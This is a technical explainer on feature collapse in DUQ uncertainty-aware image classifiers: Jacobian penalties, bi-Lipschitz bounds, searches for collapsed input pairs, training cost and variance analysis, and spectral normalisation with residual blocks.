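A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the gradient of DUQ's kernel sum points in one direction in a 3,072-dimensional space. A small step in any of the 3,071 directions perpendicular to it leaves the sum almost unchanged. In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) prove more generally that if a smooth function's gradient is never zero where the function takes a given value, the inputs with that value form a surface with one dimension fewer than the input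 space. A network could therefore meet DUQ's target everywhere around an image and still have the same kernel sum along a 3,071-dimensional surface through it. The features can vary along that surface, because different feature vectors can have the same kernel sum, but the penalty does not require them to.

### Three maps that meet the target and still collapse

The map (x₁, x₂) ↦ (x₁, 0) sets the second coordinate to zero. Its Jacobian has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0) at every point, so the Jacobian's Frobenius norm is always 1 and a two-sided penalty with a target of 1 is always zero. Yet the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1000) have identical features. Applying the penalty at more points would not help, because the map already meets the target at all of them.

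The map x ↦ |x| fails in a different way. Its slope has absolute value 1 everywhere except at zero, so it erases no direction, and a small step from any nonzero point changes the output by exactly the length of the step. But −1 and 1 both map to 1. The Jacobian at any one point doesn't reveal this problem, because the problem involves two points that are far apart. A ReLU network can compute this function exactly with two units, as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

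A penalty applied only at the training points has a further weakness. Suppose the training inputs are 0 and 10, and a network computes

f(x) = ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(x − 9.5) − ReLU(x − 10.5)

This function rises with slope 1 within 0.5 of each training input and is flat everywhere else. The penalty is zero at both training inputs, which map to 0.5 and 1.5. Every input between 0.5 and 9.5 maps to 1, so these inputs are indistinguishable in feature space. Every input above 10.5 maps to 2, so an input of one million is only 0.5 away from a training point in feature space.

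### A floor under the smallest singular value

To rule out erased directions, the Jacobian's smallest singular value must stay above some positive number m. A small step v in any direction then changes the features by at least about m‖v‖. A target for the Frobenius norm does not guarantee this lower bound, because it fixes only the sum of the squared singular values, not how that sum is divided among them.

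The table compares three penalties on a Jacobian with two singular values, σ₁ and σ₂. The first, (σ₁² + σ₂² − 1)², pushes the sum of the squared singular values towards 1. The second, (σ₁² − 1)² + (σ₂² − 1)², pushes each singular value towards 1. The third adds the squared amount by which the smaller value falls below 0.5 to the squared amount by which the larger exceeds 2, so it is zero when both values lie between 0.5 and 2.

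| Singular values | Target for the sum | Target for each value | Floor of 0.5, ceiling of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.71 and 0.71 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 and 0.5 | 10.6 | 9.6 | 0 |

A Jacobian with a collapsed direction can satisfy only the target for the sum of the squared singular values. Raising that target to 2 would allow singular values of 1 and 1, but it would also allow about 1.41 and 0.

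The penalty that sets a target for the sum also does little to restore a direction that has nearly collapsed. Its derivative with respect to each singular value is proportional to that value, so if training could adjust the values directly, it would multiply them all by the same factor. Values of 0.5 and 0.01 would stop at about 1 and 0.02. The penalty with a floor would raise only the 0.01, and would keep raising it until it reached 0.5.

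Limiting the Jacobian's size may also favour collapse. In *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026) write a classifier's output at a training input x as Jx + b and limit ‖J‖² + ‖b‖², where ‖J‖ is the Frobenius norm. They prove that under this limit, the rows of the lowest-loss classifier's Jacobian are all multiples of x, so the Jacobian has at most one nonzero singular value. Their proof requires sparse data, which roughly means that the model can change its loss on any one training input without changing its loss on the others.

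The shortest row that produces a given score for an input x is a multiple of x. Suppose x = (3, 4) and the score for a class must be 10. The row (1.2, 1.6), a multiple of x, gives 3.6 + 6.4 = 10 and has length 2. The row (0, 2.5) also gives 10 but has length 2.5. Any part of a row that is perpendicular to x adds to the length, which the constraint limits, without changing the score.

This theorem does not prove that DUQ collapses, because it concerns class scores and an upper limit, whereas DUQ needs sensitive features and has a two-sided target. Walker and colleagues also found that the alignment with x weakened as they used more data augmentation, which DUQ also uses on CIFAR-10.

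### Penalties on every direction

Gropp, Atzmon and Lipman (2020), in *Isometric Autoencoders*, penalise all the singular values together. An autoencoder consists of an encoder that compresses each input into a short vector and a decoder that reconstructs the input from that vector. Their penalty on the decoder is the average of

(‖J u‖ − 1)²

over random vectors u of length 1. It resembles a two-sided gradient penalty but tests a new direction each time. If ‖J u‖ = 1 for every such u, then every singular value is 1, because each one is the factor by which J stretches some particular u. A map with this property is a local isometry, meaning that it preserves lengths over small distances.

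The penalty works well in low dimensions. Gropp and colleagues trained autoencoders to flatten curved surfaces in three-dimensional space, then measured how much the decoder stretched the edges of a fine triangular grid. A perfect isometry would stretch every edge by a factor of 1. On the Swiss roll, a rolled-up sheet, the standard deviation of the stretch factors was 0.02 with the penalty and 1.63 for an ordinary autoencoder.

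Preserving lengths does not always make features more useful. In *On Geometry Regularization in Autoencoder Reduced-Order Models with Latent Neural ODE Dynamics*, Osipov (2026) used autoencoders to compress simulations of a substance that spreads, flows and reacts, then trained a second network to forecast the compressed states. One penalty, ‖JᵀJ − I‖², pushes every singular value towards 1, the target in the table. Another tested random directions, as Gropp and colleagues did. The penalties reduced the decoder's average stretch from 3.38 to 1.00 and 1.02, respectively. But both raised the mean relative error of long forecasts by 0.028, even though the autoencoders were matched for reconstruction quality.

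For DUQ, van Amersfoort and colleagues tried penalising the Jacobian of either the features or the vector of kernel values, using random projections to estimate its size. Both penalties gave good uncertainty on two moons, but not consistently, and the results on larger datasets were unsatisfactory. They attributed this to noise in the estimates. Even without noise, such a penalty would have controlled only the sum of squares of the Jacobian's entries, so it would have allowed a map like (x₁, 0), which ignores x₂.

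Some methods for training without labels may spread a network's sensitivity over many directions as a side effect. Barlow Twins, for example, compares two altered copies of each image and discourages different features from being correlated. *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (2026) derives that, for small and random alterations, this encourages the rows of the Jacobian to be perpendicular, so that different features respond to different changes in the input. The result is only a rough guide, because the alterations used in practice include crops and colour changes, which are neither small nor random in this sense.

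### Why exact isometry is too strong

Requiring all singular values to be exactly 1 everywhere would stop a classifier from learning. Suppose f is a smooth map between two spaces of the same dimension, and its Jacobian is orthogonal everywhere, so that all its singular values are 1. Then f preserves the length of every curve. It maps the straight line between two inputs to a curve of the same length, so their features cannot be farther apart than the inputs. A further argument shows that f has an inverse, whose Jacobian is also orthogonal, so the features cannot be closer together either. So f preserves all distances and must be a rigid motion, which is a combination of rotations, reflections and shifts.

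A rigid motion does not help classification. If no flat boundary can separate two classes before the motion, none can afterwards, and a Gaussian process whose kernel depends only on distance makes the same predictions from the features as from the raw pixels. A ReLU network can avoid this limitation because it is not smooth, but only by folding the space as |x| does, which can bring back feature collapse.

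An isometry has more freedom when it maps to more dimensions, but it may need many of them. Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-Lipschitz Autoencoder With Injectivity Guarantee*, note that preserving lengths exactly can require more than 50 dimensions for a curved surface of dimension 10. They prove that 20 are enough for a bi-Lipschitz map, which only has to keep distortion within fixed limits.

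### Floors, ceilings and folds

Zhan and colleagues replace exact isometry with a penalty that keeps all singular values between 1/κ and κ for a chosen κ above 1. The floor-and-ceiling penalty in the table is the case κ = 2. They prove that these limits are equivalent to the bi-Lipschitz condition if the map is already known to be one-to-one with a smooth inverse. Without that assumption, |x| would be a counterexample.

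The theorem also measures distance along the surfaces, whereas DUQ and Gaussian processes use straight-line distance. The earlier circle example, t ↦ (cos t, sin t), becomes one-to-one and meets the theorem's conditions if t stays between 0 and 6.28. The two ends of the arc are then 6.28 apart along the circle but only about 0.003 apart in a straight line, so a DUQ or Gaussian process output layer would treat them as almost the same point.

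To prevent folds, Zhan and colleagues add a term that compares pairs of distant inputs and raises the loss if their features are too close together. For |x|, the pair −1 and 1 would receive a large penalty. On a Swiss roll with a strip cut out, their method preserved the shape of the sheet, while every method they tested that penalised derivatives without such a term failed to do so. The term requires the distance between every pair of training inputs, so the time and memory it needs grow with the square of the dataset's size.

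*A shape-similarity latent space for fluid interfaces* (2026) reports a similar problem with droplet shapes. A baseline with an isometry penalty reconstructed the shapes several times better than the paper's own method but was several times worse at keeping similar shapes together. The paper attributes the weaker grouping partly to folding, which a penalty applied point by point cannot detect, and partly to measuring straight-line distances between shapes that lie on a sphere.

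Constraining each layer separately can prevent folds without comparing pairs, because a chain of one-to-one maps is one-to-one. *Distance-informed Neural Processes* (2025) penalises the smallest and largest singular values of every weight matrix and uses activation functions such as leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope for negative inputs where an ordinary ReLU is flat. But the limits multiply from layer to layer. If each of ten layers can halve a distance, the whole network can shrink it about a thousandfold, so the guaranteed minimum distance may be too small to be of much use.

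In *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization*, Kinoshita and Toyoizumi (2024) object that a penalty like DUQ's doesn't guarantee that the trained network is bi-Lipschitz. They build the guarantee into the architecture by making the features the gradient of a strongly convex function, one that curves upwards by at least a fixed amount α in every direction. In one dimension, the gradient of such a function always increases with a slope of at least α, so it can't flatten out or fold back like |x|. In higher dimensions, the features of any two inputs are at least α times as far apart as the inputs themselves. A second setting, β, limits them to at most α + β times as far apart.

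Kinoshita and Toyoizumi put this network inside DUQ in place of the gradient penalty. On the two moons dataset, with α = 2 and β = 4, the region of high confidence fitted the data more tightly than DUQ's. On Fashion-MNIST, the AUROC for detecting MNIST digits rose from 0.862 to 0.896, and for NotMNIST letters from 0.900 to 0.964. But the Fashion-MNIST network had α = 0, which guarantees no minimum sensitivity, so such a guarantee cannot explain the gains. Their DUQ baseline was also weak, with 88.9% accuracy compared with about 92% in the original DUQ paper.

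### No map to fewer dimensions is bi-Lipschitz

Image classifiers almost always have fewer features than pixels. DUQ's ResNet-18, for example, turns 3,072 pixel values into 512 features. Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021) prove in Theorem 1 of *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* that no function from an n-dimensional space to one with fewer dimensions is bi-Lipschitz. They note that earlier papers on distance-aware classifiers had overlooked this, and three of them had co-written the DUQ paper.

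The proof is by contradiction. A bi-Lipschitz map is continuous, and its lower bound keeps the features of any two different inputs a positive distance apart, so it is also one-to-one. But a theorem Brouwer proved in 1911 implies that no continuous map from n dimensions to fewer can be one-to-one. This still holds when the inputs are limited to valid pixel values, because Brouwer's result also applies to any open region of the space.

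The proof does not show which inputs collapse, but Smith and colleagues give a more constructive argument based on the Jacobian. With n inputs and m features, J has m rows and n columns, so its null space, the set of vectors v for which Jv = 0, has dimension at least n − m. In DUQ's network this dimension is at least 2,560 at every image, so no penalty could keep the network's response above zero in every direction.

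A step of length ε in the Jacobian's null space changes the features by order ε², because the first-order change is zero. The null space may differ from point to point, so each step uses the null space at the current point. After C/ε steps that do not cancel each other out, the input has moved a distance of order C, while the features have moved by at most about Cε. With small enough steps, inputs that far apart can therefore have features as close together as desired.

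For example, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁² + x₂² maps two dimensions to one. At any point other than the origin, the null space of its Jacobian is the direction perpendicular to the line from the origin. By Pythagoras's theorem, a step of length ε in that direction raises f by exactly ε². A walk in such steps from (1, 0) to about (0, 1) follows a quarter circle of length 1.57 and ends 1.41 from its starting point. Over the whole walk, f rises by 0.025 with 100 equal steps, but by only 0.00025 with 10,000.

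### Searching for collapsed pairs

Smith and colleagues turned this argument into a search for distant images with nearly the same features. Computing the full null space at every step would take too long for a large network, so their main procedure uses a single gradient:

1. Record the features y₀ of a starting image and move the image very slightly, since the gradient in the next step is not defined at the starting image itself.
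2. Compute the gradient of ‖f(x) − y₀‖, the distance from the current features to the original ones.
3. Pick a random direction and remove the part of it that lies along this gradient.
4. Take a small step in the remaining direction, then repeat from step 2.

Smith and colleagues ran the search on residual networks trained on CIFAR-10, with and without spectral normalisation. Without it, the search moved images by an average of 4.48 while their features moved by only 0.67. With the tightest normalisation, a similar move changed the features by 0.89. The constraint made the features somewhat more sensitive, but the search still found directions in which they changed little. The feature distances are not close to zero because finite steps accumulate error, so the experiment found strong compression rather than exact collapse. They did not test networks trained with DUQ's penalty.

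Balasubramanian and colleagues used a similar search to find much larger changes. They started from an image of one class and moved towards an image of another. At each step they removed the part of the move that would change the network's confidence and added a small correction to offset any loss. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet remained highly confident that a picture showed a goose while the search turned it into what was clearly a Scottish terrier. The same was true for all pairs of five images from different classes, and for a network trained to resist small malicious changes. The search kept only the confidence constant, so the features may well have changed. But DUQ's penalty also acts on a single output number, which leaves the same kind of freedom.

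### Why the penalty may help anyway

DUQ's penalty improves the detection of unfamiliar images on CIFAR-10, but no proof explains why. It may help partly by preventing the simplest form of collapse, in which a network becomes nearly constant over large regions. On the two moons dataset, van Amersfoort and colleagues found that DUQ was confident in patches far from the data when trained with either no penalty or a one-sided penalty. These patches disappeared with the two-sided penalty, which suggests that punishing small gradients matters. But two moons is an easy case, because its inputs lie in a plane, where the gradient leaves only one direction free.

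Van Amersfoort and colleagues suspect that the penalty matters more when the images within a class vary a lot. Aeroplanes, for example, come in many shapes and appear against many backgrounds, so moving them all to one centroid discards many differences, some of which may be needed to recognise that an image is unfamiliar. This would fit the larger gain on CIFAR-10 than on Fashion-MNIST, but they did not test the idea.

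Another possible explanation is that the penalty acts in a different direction at each image. Each gradient constrains only one direction out of 3,072, but all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images share the same network weights. If their gradients point in many different directions, training may more easily produce a network that stays broadly sensitive than one with exactly one sensitive direction at each image. This is also a conjecture, and measuring the singular values of the feature Jacobian with and without the penalty would test it directly.

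It may also matter that ordinary unfamiliar images were not found by searching for pairs that collapse. A map that keeps 512 perpendicular directions out of 3,072 and erases the rest collapses infinitely many pairs of inputs, but a difference in a random direction keeps on average about √(512/3072), or 41%, of its length, so two inputs 80 apart would typically have features about 33 apart. Differences between real images are far from random, and a trained network may erase exactly the ones that matter, so this calculation doesn't guarantee that the features of real images stay apart. But it fits Smith and colleagues' observation that collapsed pairs seem to be rare among natural images, even though a search can find them.

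## What the penalty costs to compute

DUQ's gradient penalty makes training several times slower but does not slow down prediction. Training is slower because the penalty requires double backpropagation, the two-stage differentiation that Drucker and Le Cun introduced.

### One training step

An ordinary training step has a forward pass, which computes the outputs and stores the intermediate values, and a backward pass, which uses those values to find how the loss depends on every weight. With DUQ's penalty, a step goes as follows:

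1. Run a batch of images forward to get the kernel values and the classification loss.
2. Run backwards from the sum of the kernel values to the pixels. This gives one gradient per image. The software records the operations of this backward run, which it would normally discard.
3. Compute the penalty from the norms of these gradients and add it to the classification loss.
4. Run backwards from the total loss to the weights, through both the forward pass and the recorded gradient calculation, and update the weights.

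A network with two weights, w and v, shows what step 4 involves. Let h = wx and y = vh², with x, w and v all equal to 1. The forward pass gives h = 1 and y = 1, and the backward pass to the input gives the gradient g = 2vhw = 2. With a target of 1, the penalty (g − 1)² is 1. The weight w affects g both directly as a factor and indirectly through h. Each effect contributes 2 to the derivative of g with respect to w, for a total of 4. The derivative of the penalty with respect to w is therefore 2(g − 1) × 4 = 8. Lowering w to 0.9 reduces g to 1.62 and the penalty to 0.38.

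The indirect effect through h exists only because y is a curved function of h. Varga and colleagues point out that small changes in the biases (the constants that each layer adds) do not change the Jacobian of a ReLU network's logits, so a penalty on that Jacobian has zero gradient with respect to the biases. DUQ's kernels are curved, so its penalty can affect the biases too.

### Extra time and memory

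Counting only multiplications by the weights gives a rough estimate of the extra work. An ordinary training step takes three units of work per layer, one for the forward pass, one to carry the gradient back to the previous layer, and one to compute the gradient for the layer's own weights. With the penalty, a step takes six units per layer, twice as many. The forward pass and the backward pass to the pixels take one unit each, and differentiating them takes another two units each.

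Measured running times can be longer than the operation count suggests. Van Amersfoort and colleagues timed a pass through CIFAR-10 at 27 seconds for DUQ without the penalty and 103 seconds with it, which is 3.8 times as long. Plausible reasons for the gap are that the count leaves out batch normalisation, activation functions and the movement of data in memory, and that software libraries often have less efficient routines for second derivatives than for first ones. The timings do not show how much each contributes.

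Memory use also rises, because step 4 needs the intermediate values of the gradient calculation as well as those of the forward pass. A layer with 64 channels on a 32 × 32 image produces 65,536 values. For a batch of 128 images stored at four bytes per value, that is about 34 megabytes, and the penalty requires roughly as much again for the layer's gradients. A user whose graphics processor (GPU) has little free memory may have to use smaller batches.

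The penalty affects which weights training finds, but it adds no computation at test time, when a prediction needs only a forward pass through the finished network. Van Amersfoort and colleagues found DUQ 25% slower than a softmax network at test time, but this must come from the kernel output layer. Even that is a little surprising, because DUQ's ten class matrices take about 2.6 million multiplications per image, while a single 3 × 3 convolution with 64 input and 64 output channels takes 38 million on a 32 × 32 image. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2022) reports no such slowdown, with DUQ taking 0.35 milliseconds per image and softmax 0.36.

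### One output or many

A full Jacobian with C outputs takes C backward runs to the pixels, while DUQ's kernel sum needs only one, and step 4 must then differentiate all of them. By the same count, a training step takes 3(1 + C) units, which is 1 + C times the ordinary amount. That factor is 2 for a single number, 11 for ten kernel values and 513 for the 512 features of DUQ's ResNet-18. If an ordinary pass through the data takes 27 seconds, a pass would take about five minutes when penalising the kernel values and almost four hours when penalising the features. Over DUQ's 75 training passes, penalising the full feature Jacobian would take about 12 days, while penalising the sum takes a little over two hours.

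According to *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, Sokolić and colleagues (2017) computed the exact Jacobian for small networks but had to penalise each layer's Jacobian separately for tasks with many classes. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the exact method would be impractical there.

### Estimating the Jacobian from random projections

A random projection avoids most of this cost by combining the outputs into one number with random weights. Let z be the vector of C outputs, J its Jacobian and v a random vector of length 1. The gradient of the single number v · z with respect to the input is Jᵀv, so it takes only one backward run. Its squared length is

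‖Jᵀv‖² = vᵀJJᵀv = Σ_i Σ_j v_i v_j (JJᵀ)_ij

If all directions of v are equally likely, v_i v_j averages to zero for i ≠ j, because each entry is as likely to be positive as negative. The squares v_i² add up to 1 and all have the same average, which must be 1/C. Only the diagonal terms of JJᵀ remain, and their sum is the squared Frobenius norm. Hence

‖J‖² = C × average of ‖Jᵀv‖²

where ‖J‖ is the Frobenius norm. The quantity C‖Jᵀv‖² is therefore an unbiased estimate of the squared norm, which means that it is correct on average.

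The matrix used earlier, with rows (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1), has a squared Frobenius norm of 3.28. The estimate is 2 × 1.8² = 6.48 if v points along (1, 1) and 2 × 0.2² = 0.08 if v points along (1, −1). The average over all directions is 3.28, but a single draw can be far off.

The algorithm in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* adds this estimate to the training loss:

1. Run the batch forward and keep the outputs z for each image.
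2. For each image, draw C numbers from a standard Gaussian distribution and divide them by the length of the resulting vector to get v.
3. Compute v · z for each image, add up the results over the batch, and differentiate the total with respect to the images.
4. Square the length of each image's gradient, multiply by C and average over the batch. If there are several projections per image, average over those too.
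5. Multiply by a penalty weight, add the result to the classification loss and run backwards to the weights.

The paper's formula for the estimate leaves out the factor C, although the algorithm includes it. When the penalty only shrinks the Jacobian, the omission makes the penalty C times weaker, and a larger weight compensates. In a two-sided penalty, the omission would change the target. With ten outputs, setting the uncorrected estimate to 1 would set the squared Frobenius norm to 10.

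With one projection, training a small convolutional network on MNIST took about 1.3 times as long as ordinary training. The largest increase in the paper was for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where training took about twice as long, in line with the count of multiplications. With batches of 100 MNIST images, the approximation gave nearly the same accuracy and final Jacobian size as the exact method.

Varga and colleagues had used the same estimate in 2017. Training on 2,000 MNIST images, they reached 97.79% accuracy with random projections and 97.76% with the exact Frobenius norm.

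### Why the estimates were too noisy for DUQ

Van Amersfoort and colleagues also tried penalties on the features and on the separate kernel values, and blamed the poor results on noise in such estimates. But the same kind of estimate worked well in the other two papers, with only one projection per image.

A penalty that shrinks the Jacobian adds the estimate directly to the loss, so positive and negative errors cancel over a batch. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* proves that, for C classes, the variance of one estimate is at most 2(C − 1)/(C + 2) times the square of the true value. For ten classes, the standard deviation is at most 1.22 times the true value. Averaging over 100 images with independent projections reduces the error to about 12%.

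A two-sided penalty squares the difference between the estimate and its target, and squared errors do not cancel. The following argument is a derivation from the paper's variance formula, not an experimental result. Let q be the true squared Frobenius norm at an image and Q a random estimate of it with the correct average. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so

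average of (Q − 1)² = (q − 1)² + Var(Q)

The network is therefore trained on the intended penalty plus the variance of the estimate. Averaging over a larger batch does not remove the extra term, because every image contributes its own variance. For random vectors of length 1, the paper's formula can be rearranged as

Var(Q) = 2/(C + 2) × Σ_{i<j} (σ_i² − σ_j²)²

where σ_1 to σ_C are the singular values, including any that are zero, and the sum runs over all pairs. The variance is zero only if all the singular values are equal. For the matrix with singular values 1.8 and 0.2, it is ½ × (3.24 − 0.04)² = 5.12, so the standard deviation is 2.26 around a true value of 3.28.

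The extra term usefully favours spreading the network's sensitivity evenly over the outputs, which the exact penalty does not. For the collapsed Jacobian with singular values 1 and 0, the exact penalty is zero, but the average penalty with random projections is 0.5. If both singular values are 0.71, the squared norm is still 1 and the variance is zero, so the average penalty is also zero.

But equal singular values may be incompatible with good classification, since a classifier has to respond more to some changes than to others. If one singular value σ dominates and the rest are close to zero, the average penalty is about

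(σ² − 1)² + 2(C − 1)/(C + 2) × σ⁴

The noisy penalty has its minimum at σ² = 0.4 with ten outputs and at about 0.33 with 512, so it pulls the squared norm well below its target of 1. It therefore behaves partly like the older penalties that shrink the Jacobian, although it was meant to keep the features sensitive. This could explain the poor results on larger datasets, but van Amersfoort and colleagues did not test that explanation.

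They tried to reduce the noise by using the same random projection for every image in a batch, but this would not have solved the problem, because each image's penalty still contains the variance of its own estimate. Sharing a projection also means that images with similar Jacobians have similar errors, so the errors no longer cancel over the batch.

Averaging n independent projections divides the variance by n, but with ten kernel values, ten projections take as much computation as the exact Jacobian. A correction that takes less computation is to draw two independent estimates of q, Q₁ and Q₂, and use (Q₁ − 1)(Q₂ − 1) as the penalty. Because their errors are independent, this product averages to exactly (q − 1)², which removes the bias. Individual values still fluctuate, and the correction takes two backward runs to the pixels instead of one.

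The variance also depends on the type of random vector. Varga and colleagues also tried picking one output at random, which gives another unbiased estimate of the squared norm. The variance of this estimate depends on how much the Jacobian's rows differ in length. A Jacobian made up of two identical rows therefore gives zero variance, even though one of its singular values is zero. A two-sided penalty using this estimate would not encourage evenly spread sensitivity.

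### Measured training times

The table brings together the published timings. The last column divides each time by that of an ordinary softmax network in the same comparison.

| Comparison | Method | Training time | Relative to softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Amersfoort and colleagues, ResNet-18 | Softmax | 21 s per pass through the data | 1.0 |
| | DUQ without penalty | 27 s | 1.3 |
| | DUQ with penalty | 103 s | 4.9 |
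| | Ensemble of five | 105 s | 5.0 |
| The paper that introduced DUE | DUQ with penalty | – | 3.5 |
| Postels and colleagues, ResNet-50 | Softmax | 1.14 ms per image | 1.0 |
| | DDU | 2.26 ms | 2.0 |
| | SNGP | 2.47 ms | 2.2 |
| | DUQ with penalty | 3.68 ms | 3.2 |

Van Amersfoort and colleagues used a GeForce 1080 Ti, a consumer GPU, and Postels and colleagues used a V100, a data-centre GPU, so the ratios are more comparable than the absolute times. DUQ took between 3.2 and 4.9 times as long as a softmax network. Some of the extra time does not come from the penalty, since DUQ without it already took 27 seconds, compared with 21 for the softmax network. Based on the number of multiplications, a separate forward pass to update the centroids would take about 7 seconds, close to that 6-second difference.

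So training DUQ once takes almost as much computation as training an ensemble of five networks. When making predictions, however, van Amersfoort and colleagues found DUQ about four times faster than the ensemble. It also stores one network instead of five. A hospital that trains a classifier once and runs it on thousands of scans a day would benefit, but a researcher who retrains often and makes few predictions would gain little. Choosing the penalty weight takes further computation, because each candidate value requires a new training run.

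Postels and colleagues also list training and prediction times for DUE, but both are identical to DDU's, and the row cites the DDU paper. They left DUE out of their other experiments because it was so similar to SNGP. The DUE row is probably a copying error, so it should not count as a separate measurement.

### Why the cost of spectral normalisation varies

DDU and SNGP use spectral normalisation, which estimates the largest singular value of each layer's weights and rescales the weights if that value is too large. Postels and colleagues estimate that this adds as much work per training step as running the layers on one more image. The gradient penalty adds work for every image in the batch. With 128 images per batch, spectral normalisation should by this estimate add less than 1% to the forward pass. But they measured DDU taking twice as long to train as softmax. DDU fits its Gaussians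 after training, so that step does not explain the difference.

The number of multiplications is a poor guide to running time because GPUs handle small operations less efficiently than large ones. Spectral normalisation adds several small operations for every layer, and a ResNet-50 has about 50 layers. Each operation has a fixed startup time and can leave much of the GPU idle while it runs. This explanation is a conjecture, but if it is correct, the measured running time depends heavily on the implementation.

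A fixed overhead per training step would also make the extra time per image depend on the batch size. If the batches had 128 images, DDU's extra 1.12 milliseconds per image would be 143 milliseconds per step. If that amount is fixed, batches of 1,024 images would reduce the extra time to 0.14 milliseconds per image, making DDU about 12% slower than softmax.

Larger images have a similar effect. A typical ImageNet input of 224 × 224 pixels has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image, so each convolution takes about 49 times as much computation, but the number of convolution weights stays the same. A method whose computation depends only on the weights then adds a smaller fraction to training time, while the gradient penalty still multiplies all of it. Accurate measurements can therefore show spectral normalisation adding almost nothing to training time in one comparison and doubling it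 in another.

SNGP and DDU added little absolute time at prediction. Postels and colleagues measured 0.44 milliseconds per image for SNGP and 0.49 for DDU, compared with 0.36 for softmax. Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the same network repeatedly with random units switched off, took 5.17 milliseconds with ten runs.

### Cheaper ways to apply a penalty

Double backpropagation is not the only way to control a Jacobian. Walker and colleagues describe a finite-difference version, which adds a small random step ε to the input and measures how much the output changes. If the entries of ε have variance s², then the average of

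‖f(x + ε) − f(x)‖² / s²

approaches the squared Frobenius norm as s shrinks. This needs a second forward pass but no second derivatives. By the count of multiplications, two forward passes and their backward passes take six units, the same as double backpropagation. Any saving would have to come from using the faster, standard routines for first derivatives.

Too large a step can cross into a region where a ReLU network has a different Jacobian, while too small a step can let rounding errors swamp the change in the output, especially in the low-precision number formats that speed up training on recent GPUs. The estimate is also random, so a two-sided penalty again includes its variance. For small Gaussian steps the variance is 2Σσ_i⁴, which is zero only if the whole Jacobian is zero, so this term always pushes the network towards less sensitivity. For the example matrix the variance is 21,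 compared with 5.12 for output vectors of length 1.

Finite differences can also measure a single output's gradient. Varga and colleagues describe a method by Ororbia and colleagues that finds a small change to the input that raises the loss, then penalises the difference in loss between the original and changed inputs. The same approach could in principle work for DUQ's kernel sum, using a small step along its gradient. The first backward pass would only supply the step's direction, so the software would not need to differentiate through it.

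Walker and colleagues tested several ways of estimating and penalising the Jacobian on a fully connected network trained on MNIST. Using a single random projection of the outputs worked best. This method can reuse the forward pass already needed for the classification loss, whereas their method for random input directions requires an extra forward pass.

A penalty can also make up for its extra computation by reducing the number of passes through the data. Walker and colleagues studied grokking, in which accuracy on new data improves only long after accuracy on the training data has levelled off. On a small part of MNIST, their penalty cut the passes needed to reach good accuracy on new data from 2,070 to 329. Even if each pass took twice as long, training would take about a third of the time. On a modular addition task, however, the number fell only from 265 to 166, so training would take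 longer if the penalty doubled the time per pass. These were small networks in settings chosen to produce grokking, and the penalty only shrinks the Jacobian, so the results do not show that DUQ would need fewer passes on CIFAR-10.

A simpler way to reduce training time is to apply the penalty at only some steps. In DUQ's timings, the penalty accounts for 76 of the 103 seconds that a pass through CIFAR-10 takes, so applying it at every fourth step would reduce the pass to about 46 seconds. Multiplying the penalty weight by four would keep the penalty's average strength the same, but each penalised step would then change the network's weights more abruptly. Experiments would be needed to show whether the features stay as sensitive.

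## Spectral normalisation with residual connections

SNGP, DUE and DDU counter feature collapse through the network's structure, without adding a penalty to the loss. They use residual blocks, which add a learned function g(x) to their input x. Spectral normalisation limits how much g(x) can change when x changes, so g(x) cannot cancel the differences between inputs that the block preserves by adding x.

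### Power iteration and rescaling

A fully connected layer computes Wx + b, so its Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm of the weight matrix W. Finding all the singular values of W at every training step would take too long, but power iteration can estimate the largest one with a few multiplications:

1. Start with a random vector v of length 1.
2. Compute Wv and divide the result by its length to get u.
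3. Compute Wᵀu. Its length is the estimate of the spectral norm.
4. Divide Wᵀu by its length to get a new v, and return to step 2.

Each round turns v further towards the direction that W stretches most. For the earlier matrix with rows (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1), whose spectral norm is 1.8, one round starting from v = (1, 0) already gives an estimate of 1.789. The estimate is never too high, because the matrix cannot stretch any vector by more than its spectral norm.

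The weights change only slightly from one training step to the next, so implementations keep the latest v and run one more round at each step. Liu and colleagues found that one round per step was enough for SNGP. If the estimate s is larger than a chosen coefficient c, the method rescales the weights:

W ← (c/s) W

If s is no larger than c, the weights do not change. Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018) developed an algorithm of this kind in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* to help networks generalise. SNGP, DUE and DDU build on it.

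Rescaling alone gives only smoothness. With c = 0.9, it halves the example matrix, reducing the singular values from 1.8 and 0.2 to 0.9 and 0.1, so the matrix shrinks inputs along the weaker direction even more.

The limits on single layers multiply. As *MaxGain* (2018) explains, a function with Lipschitz constant k₁ followed by one with constant k₂ has a constant of at most k₁k₂. ReLU has a constant of 1, so a function g made of two layers with c = 0.9 has a constant of at most 0.81. The true value can be much lower. For example, one linear layer might double the first coordinate and halve the second, and the next might do the reverse. Each has a spectral norm of 2, so the bound is 4, but the two layers together leave every input unchanged and so have a constant of 1.

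### What the residual connection adds

Let f(x) = x + g(x), where g has Lipschitz constant L below 1. For two inputs x and x′,

f(x) − f(x′) = (x − x′) + (g(x) − g(x′))

The second bracket has length at most L‖x − x′‖. At worst it points directly against the first and cancels a fraction L of it, and at most it adds the same fraction. Therefore

(1 − L)‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + L)‖x − x′‖

The lower bound provides the sensitivity that spectral normalisation alone lacks. It holds for every pair of inputs, however far apart, so it also rules out folds. For example, the function |x| folds the line by mapping −1 and 1 to the same point. It equals x + g(x) with g(x) = 2·ReLU(−x), and the condition excludes it because g has a Lipschitz constant of 2.

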